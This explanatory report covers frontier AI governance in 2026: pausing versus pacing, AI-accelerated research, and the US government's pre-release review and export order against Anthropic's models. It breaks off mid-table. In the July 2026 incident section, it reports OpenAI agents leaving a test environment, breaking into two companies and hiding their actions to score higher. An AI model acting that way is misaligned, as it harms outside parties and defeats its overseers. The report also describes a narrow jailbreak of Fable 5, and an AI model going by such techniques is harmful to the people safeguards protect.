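# Governing frontier AI without an international pause: the available mechanisms and the obstacles to each

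## Frontier AI, self-improving research and the problem of slowing down alone

Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, agreements and company commitments through which governments and developers try to control the most capable AI systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so a model from the 2024 frontier is well behind it in 2026. Most developers of frontier models are American. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The strongest Chinese developers are some months behind.

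In this debate, a pause means a halt to training or improving frontier models, while pacing means limiting how fast their capabilities advance. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026), the former US Treasury official Connor Martin attributed the industry's preference for pacing to a kind of fatalism. He said people in the industry assume that someone will eventually build whatever can be built, so they see an indefinite halt as impractical but think slowing improvement might leave time for safeguards.

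As of early December 2026, no international pause exists, and the leading companies have not agreed on a limit to their pace. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, still discussed shared limits as a proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Governments have had to work with narrower tools: pre-release review, voluntary accords, safety laws, chip controls, and talks with one another.

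Much of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which then speed it up further. Companies use the term in a weak and a strong sense. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a policy blueprint from June 2026, applies it to any AI development that AI accelerates, and OpenAI says there that it sees "early signs" of this in today's systems. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says nobody has reached that point.

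### How large is a training run?

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. One can count it in chips or in operations performed, and a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Several laws use the total number of FLOP spent on training to decide which models they cover, and a standard approximation gives that total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

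Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the 10^25 threshold in European Union law and below the 10^26 threshold in California law.

The approximation covers pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that now matters a great deal, in which developers reward a model for good answers and successful actions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining results were roughly equal. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Better algorithms and data also let developers get more out of the same number of operations each year, so the models that fall below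 a fixed FLOP threshold become steadily stronger.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the fullest public figures from inside a developer. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure only quantity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would without AI.

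Such polls are weak evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had examined an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little information about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

The code figure is harder to dismiss than it looks. Anthropic itself invokes Amdahl's law, the computing rule that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Thomas Kwa of METR applied similar reasoning to the eightfold rise in code. If engineers spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, even instantaneous coding could only double their code output. An eightfold rise therefore means that the other work sped up too, or that engineers now write a lot of code they would once have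 thought not worth writing. Kwa's colleagues disagree about how much this implies for research itself.

Anthropic's controlled tests come closer to research. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing models with each other and with the human.

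In a more open-ended trial, Anthropic had agents built on Claude work on the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

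Humans still choose what to work on. Anthropic selected 129 moments because the researcher had gone down a wrong track, and asked its models for a better next step. A second model, which could see how the session ended, rated the AI's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the AI's suggestion won only about 20% of the time.

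In November 2026 the evidence became stronger but harder to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators deep access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) summarises the public findings. Anthropic's capabilities advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and AI automation is probably most of the reason the faster pace continues. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

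Cotra then estimated how much faster the researchers must be working. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add. If both had been growing at the same rate and compute growth is unchanged, doubling the total growth rate requires algorithmic progress to go three times as fast (1 + 1 = 2 becomes 1 + 3 = 4). Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress varies with the square root of each, so a two- to threefold rise in algorithmic progress takes four to nine times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guesses that the present multiple is about ten. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. Cotra grants that the assumption behind each step could be far off.

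In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a more ordinary explanation of the doubling. OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning and agents were still too weak to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's models show one such break, about a year later, so Anthropic may simply have made the same jump late. Findings by Epoch AI, a research group, fit this reading. Progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures of capability, but not on the fourth, which gives models few attempts and no tools. The explanation accounts well for the timing, but it does not answer METR's claim about why the pace has held up since. The reasons for that claim are redacted.

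OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log(p) over text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to METR's plot of these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

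The cause of the break is unresolved. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president had described its model from about March 2026 as combining two years of research. A backlog of ordinary human research, followed by a rapid increase in scale, would produce a break at the same point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The data show that OpenAI's pretraining got much better in 2026, but not whether AI did the work behind the improvement.

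### Forecasts

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. Others have given dates or odds for self-improving AI research more broadly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his position within three months (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Two weeks after he described that change, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated the question (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a starker figure (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

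| Forecaster | Forecast, November 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | One in three chance, with no slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year | Mowshowitz |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Superintelligence in 2027; above 50% for an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Patel |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI equal to the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months; equal to the best experts in every field by 2030 | Patel |
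| Ege Erdil | About 20% for the same explosion before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation | Patel |

The rows do not all describe the same event, and Erdil's 2040 forecast is less of an outlier than it looks. A one in five chance before 2029 leaves little time to build a treaty, and Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that a serious plan is needed whichever number is right.

Patel's shift rests largely on how fast AI improved in fields where a machine can check the answer, especially mathematics, and on the belief that much of AI research resembles those fields. One reader replied that daily use of AI in a real job showed no such improvement. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) partly agreed, saying that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this holds them back in most office work.

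A more technical objection is that some algorithmic improvements pay off only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the invented example of a technique worth a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. If past progress came from such techniques, it was partly due to growing compute, and if compute stopped growing, AI's improvements to software would bring less progress. Davidson thinks the effect is small, based on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

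### The incident of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had left a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face (a platform where developers share open AI models) and Modal Labs. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and they hid what they were doing. They were taking a cybersecurity test, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that month that they were trying to score higher.

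Until then, warnings about loss of control had rested on arguments and laboratory demonstrations. In this case, a leading developer had lost control of its own system and harmed outsiders. It happened during a test, without a public release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach to register "viscerally". He paused the company's model training and later said that developers might have to pace themselves so that society could adapt. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter that summer. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in an essay, and the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day. Martin also names other causes, including an Anthropic report on users who had sought help with research relevant to bioweapons.

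### What a coordinated pause would take

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a detailed text for a pause, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is a nonprofit whose researchers think that developers are not on track to ensure the safety of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

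The ceiling is low enough that even some models well short of the frontier would exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would exceed the ceiling by a factor of 36. They chose a conservative number because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins.

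To enforce the limit, coalition governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and check whether their owners were training new models or only running old ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Better algorithms would still improve capabilities within the limit, so the coalition would also prohibit some research, though that prohibition is perhaps the hardest part to police.

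Anthropic's conditions overlap with this. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped, with agreed rules on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides disputes. The company is more pessimistic than the drafters about verification, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Scher and colleagues answer that frontier training needs thousands of specialised and expensive chips, which governments can find. That argument weakens as algorithms improve, because the same capability then takes fewer chips, and the drafters also warn that delay makes monitoring harder.

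They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both paused without enforcing the rule elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They admit that the draft would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead and expose secrets to inspectors. They wrote in November 2025 that the political will did not exist. Since then, several of the companies concerned have publicly asked for restraint, but no government has adopted the draft.

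### The choice facing each developer

The Council on Foreign Relations and Axios describe the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to pace or race. The numbers are illustrative, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both paced. Trusting B more does not change A's choice. If A believes that B will pace with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from pacing and 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1 from racing, so racing is better by one for any p.

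If the value of racing alone falls from 4 to 2, the game becomes an assurance game, or stag hunt. A now does better to pace if B paces, getting 3 instead of 2, but still does better to race if B races. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A believes B will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so A paces when p is above one half.

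Martin says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, such assurance would be useless, because a company certain of its rival's restraint would race even harder. So if the companies mean what they say, they are closer to the assurance game, and verification could be enough. If they do not, someone has to make racing alone less attractive, for instance through penalties. A company that comes to fear losing control of its own models also values winning less, which is one way to interpret the effect of what happened in July.

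Financial incentives work against slowing down. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after the calls for a slowdown. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to AI. There are also more than two real developers, and they face the choice again every few months, which affects how long any agreement could hold.

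### Could a few company heads settle it?

Some people who write about AI risk think the problem is easier than all this suggests. Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all warned that AI could be catastrophic. They are rich, capable and well connected. If the four decided they wanted a mutual pause, they could surely bring their organisations along and find people to work out how to enforce it. China's leader would have to agree as well, but it is not clear that anyone has seriously tried to find out what terms he would accept.

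One reply is that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis keep their authority only as long as their organisations keep making progress in AI. Investors, boards and staff could replace or desert a chief executive who stopped. Musk owns more of what he runs but still needs outside capital. Other critics doubt the warnings, since talk of dangerous technology also attracts investors.

A less cynical reply is that the head of each company may prefer the race. Suppose two companies can either agree to take half of the future each, or race, with each having a 49% chance of getting all of it and a 2% chance that everything is destroyed. Racing gives each a lower expected share, 49% rather than 50%. A company would choose it only if having everything were worth more than about 2.04 times as much as having half (1/0.49), or if it overrated its own chances, as rivals have often done before wars. Distrust can have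 the same effect, since a developer that considers its own methods safe and a competitor's reckless may see winning as the responsible course.

The optimistic view got a partial test in September 2026, when the heads of four leading American developers agreed in public, within about a day, that the technology should advance more slowly. Three months later they had no common limit. OpenAI had argued in June that democratic governments, not any one lab or company, should set the pace. It also asked for legal certainty that developers may collaborate on safety, which they would need before making even a modest deal among themselves.

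## The US government's review of models before release and its order against Anthropic

US federal officials now examine some frontier models before release, and in June 2026 they forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using. Congress had passed no law for either purpose. The officials relied on a voluntary programme, export law and companies' willingness to do as they asked.

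### From Mythos to the executive order

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company shared it with selected partners instead of releasing it publicly, The Information reported. Concern about the model prompted President Trump to pursue an executive order. A May draft would have given the government 90 days of access to each new model. Trump rejected that draft and on 2 June signed a version with 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026).

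Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells several agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, not from public release as press reports usually describe it, so the public may wait longer.

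All of this is voluntary for developers. The order says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot use the order to challenge the decision in court. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so skill at biology or AI research would not bring a model above the threshold.

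### The letter of 12 June

A week after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic probe Fable's safeguards.

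On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an administration official who said the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success.

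The government did not publish its legal reasoning, but Rozenshtein (2026) reconstructed the most likely version in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports that bear on national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods and "technology", meaning certain kinds of information. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule exempts lawful permanent residents but applies to, for example, a foreign engineer on a work visa.

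An agency that wants to control something new normally proposes a rule and invites public comments, which can take months. The bureau can avoid the delay by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular item. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

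Later evidence supports this reconstruction. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the restrictions on 30 June, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any export of the models, "including deemed export" (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

### Is using a model remotely an export?

Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis was plausible but that its strength depends on whether the department was controlling the model's weights, its outputs or the use of the running model.

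The weights fit best because they are the technology itself. But ordinary customers never receive them, since the model runs on a server and they get only its answers. A control on weights would therefore not have affected those customers, while restricting Anthropic's foreign researchers, possibly including people needed to repair the flaw.

Outputs are a harder case. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some software for cyberattacks. An answer from Fable 5 that explains how to build such software could count as controlled technology, but most of its answers could not. To ban all foreign use on this ground, the department would have to argue that the safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

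Treating use of a model as the export would justify the widest order, but this reading has the least support in past practice. Export controls have traditionally not applied when foreigners use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The government could reply that the bill may simply clarify an existing power. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the dispute ended with the question undecided.

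Another weakness of using export law to shut down a model is that it restricts only foreigners. Americans lost access under the order only because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality. The next developer might build such checks in advance and keep serving Americans, although it would still lose its foreign customers, and its foreign staff could not use the model.

### Two accounts of the flaw

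The government and Anthropic agree that their dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had found one for Fable 5.

Rozenshtein relays the government's side as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the safeguards failed, and that the result enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, but the company put a consumer product ahead of safety and refused. He said the government then used export controls as a last resort.

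Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted largely of asking the model to read a specific body of code and fix its flaws. According to the company, this technique had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of attacks, and that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, new releases across the industry would essentially stop.

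Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more detail, some of it less flattering than the first statement. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models in the exploit test, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

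That is good evidence that the demonstration itself added little to what attackers could already do, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might have unlocked more with harder targets. Still, the government published no comparable evidence to support the word "weapon", and reportedly had no plan to restrict other models of similar ability.

To counter the technique, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks risky ones. It blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Another part of the Commerce Department had treated the weakness in the old safeguards as an emergency, but according to Anthropic, researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

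### GPT-5.6, and the return of Fable

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch.

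OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to around 20 organisations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, 2026). Officials approved customers case by case, but their criteria were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Altman publicly called the change "bad news". OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, 2026). The White House cleared a broad launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. The launch took place on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

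On the day of OpenAI's preview, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic meanwhile promised to give government testers expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised to provide staff to work with the testers, supply compute for government research, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. Much of this built on nearly two years of cooperation, but Anthropic made these commitments at the end of a dispute in which the government had shut down its newest products.

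### A rulebook outside public view

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, telling Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting in August agreed to the arrangement, while smaller developers did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

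Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment, employees have limited access to it, and detailed logs record who has used it. Officials from several offices take part in the review.

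*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the document. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them. The government's index, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under an exemption for classified information, which seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August.

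### Licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the system is "voluntary" in name only. It grants that no single step amounts to licensing, but the government now sets a standard for models, helps decide who gets them early, and has told one company when it could launch. After what happened to Anthropic, other developers have good reason to treat a government request as an instruction.

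A licensing system normally prohibits acting without a licence and imposes legal consequences on anyone who does. In June there was no such prohibition, so Anthropic launched Fable 5 without needing approval, and the letter came afterwards. No public rule requires developers to submit their models, and the framework does not cover open models. Legal consequences existed only in part, because the government had to use an export law to impose any.

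The release of GPT-5.6 came closer to licensing. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but the government asked for something else, and the broad launch followed the government's clearance. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and it may have agreed even without Anthropic's example. But that example would have been hard for OpenAI to ignore, and a formal licence would probably have added little in this case.

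More recent reporting also supports the critics. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. VandeHei did not name the models or say what would have happened if their developers had refused. If the account is right, the biggest American developers of closed models already work under something close to a licensing system with an unstated penalty, but other developers do not.

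One advantage of the arrangement is speed. The June letter took effect within hours, and the request to OpenAI allowed nearly two weeks of testing before a broad launch. A legislature could not have acted that quickly on a newly discovered flaw. The NSA also has staff and classified knowledge that a new regulator would take years to acquire. The arrangement gives the government considerable leverage over the companies as well. OpenAI lost 13 days and Anthropic about 18, and Anthropic had to withdraw a product it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

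Without published standards, outsiders cannot tell a sound decision from a vindictive one, and an honest official cannot prove that a decision was justified. Since February the Pentagon had been in a separate fight with Anthropic over the use of its models, and had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The order may still have been justified, and the think tank concedes that another administration might have done the same. The think tank also imagines a president who names one party's national committee a trusted partner shortly before an election but not the other's, or who holds back one company's model while a rival he has invested in releases its own.

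Courts offer companies limited help. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that companies normally use to challenge an agency. A company could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but a lawsuit is slow compared with a product launch, and it would antagonise the officials who will review the company's next model.

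Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in statute. Amodei had called for this power, and for protection against favouritism, days before the letter arrived. The think tank proposes letting the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Bills with some of these elements are before Congress.

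### Constitutional limits

A licensing statute would face a First Amendment challenge. The Supreme Court is most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), it refused to block publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it required film censors to go before a judge promptly and prove their case, with only a brief restraint in the meantime. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), it held that officials who license expression need standards that limit their discretion. If releasing a model is speech, courts would probably strike down a licensing scheme with a secret threshold and no appeal.

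Courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. Selling access to a closed model looks much like selling any other service, which the government may regulate for safety, while publishing open weights looks more like publishing a text. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and it treated posting the source code online as export. A federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before any final ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

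The case for treating weights as speech is weaker than the case for source code, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument, although researchers do study, alter and share them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but let the law restrict DVD-unlocking code for what it did rather than what it expressed. That reasoning could support a narrow law about proven hacking ability, but not one that made approval depend on a model's political opinions.

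The practical difficulty is greater for open-weight models. The government can switch off a closed model after release, as it did in June, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Any control therefore has to come before publication, when courts are most suspicious of restrictions. The export regulations also generally do not cover published technology and software. These obstacles may help explain why the framework excludes open models, although the administration also favours such models as policy. The exclusion means the framework does not cover Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that was among those that reproduced the exploit from the Amazon report.

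A claim that the 2018 act lets officials switch off commercial AI services could be challenged under two recent Supreme Court decisions. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political importance, and after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges interpret an agency's statute for themselves. However, judges tend to give the executive more room on national security. Informal pressure can also be challenged. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a state commission with no power to ban books sent distributors "advisory" notices that hinted at prosecution, and the Court treated the notices as censorship. A developer could make the same argument about a White House request if it could show that a threat lay behind the request and was willing to sue.

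### What happens before a release

The 30-day review applies only when a developer plans to release a model. Keeping a model for internal use does not trigger it, even if the model spends months writing the company's code and running its AI research. The review did not cover the July break-ins by OpenAI's agents for the same reason. Officials have also encouraged developers to submit models as close to public release as possible. This lets testers examine a finished product with its real safeguards, but only after most of the internal use has happened.

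In a dispute over cryptography, officials tried to intervene at an earlier stage. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. VandeHei reported that over several months Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on that mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

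The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the request was already weeks old. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but could not establish whether every company had complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency then objected to these accounts and said it was not slowing AI.

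The companies' joint statement of 5 December, which Anthropic (2026) published, does not confirm the request or announce a pause. It says researchers at both companies separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and promptly told the government. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies have restricted access to the findings, are withholding their methods, and plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027. They also argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

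If the reports are accurate, the request concerned research on unreleased models, which the executive order does not cover. It was also narrow enough to be practical, because a company can restrict one line of work to a few people without halting the rest. But officials knew about the findings because the companies had chosen to report them, and the NSA would not have known to make the request if a developer had kept its findings private.

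## The White House accord and outside evaluators inside AI companies

The executive order of June 2026 lets officials examine a model shortly before release. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September, addresses what developers do from training onwards. It consists of one page of voluntary safety commitments and one page of signatures. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

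The six companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for China's president, according to reports cited in Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. He circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it before the executives met Trump for lunch. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder also attended, but neither company signed. Both companies train their own models and run data centres that other developers depend on.

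### Four commitments and their dates

The accord sets out four layers of control but no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to some dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Commitment in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
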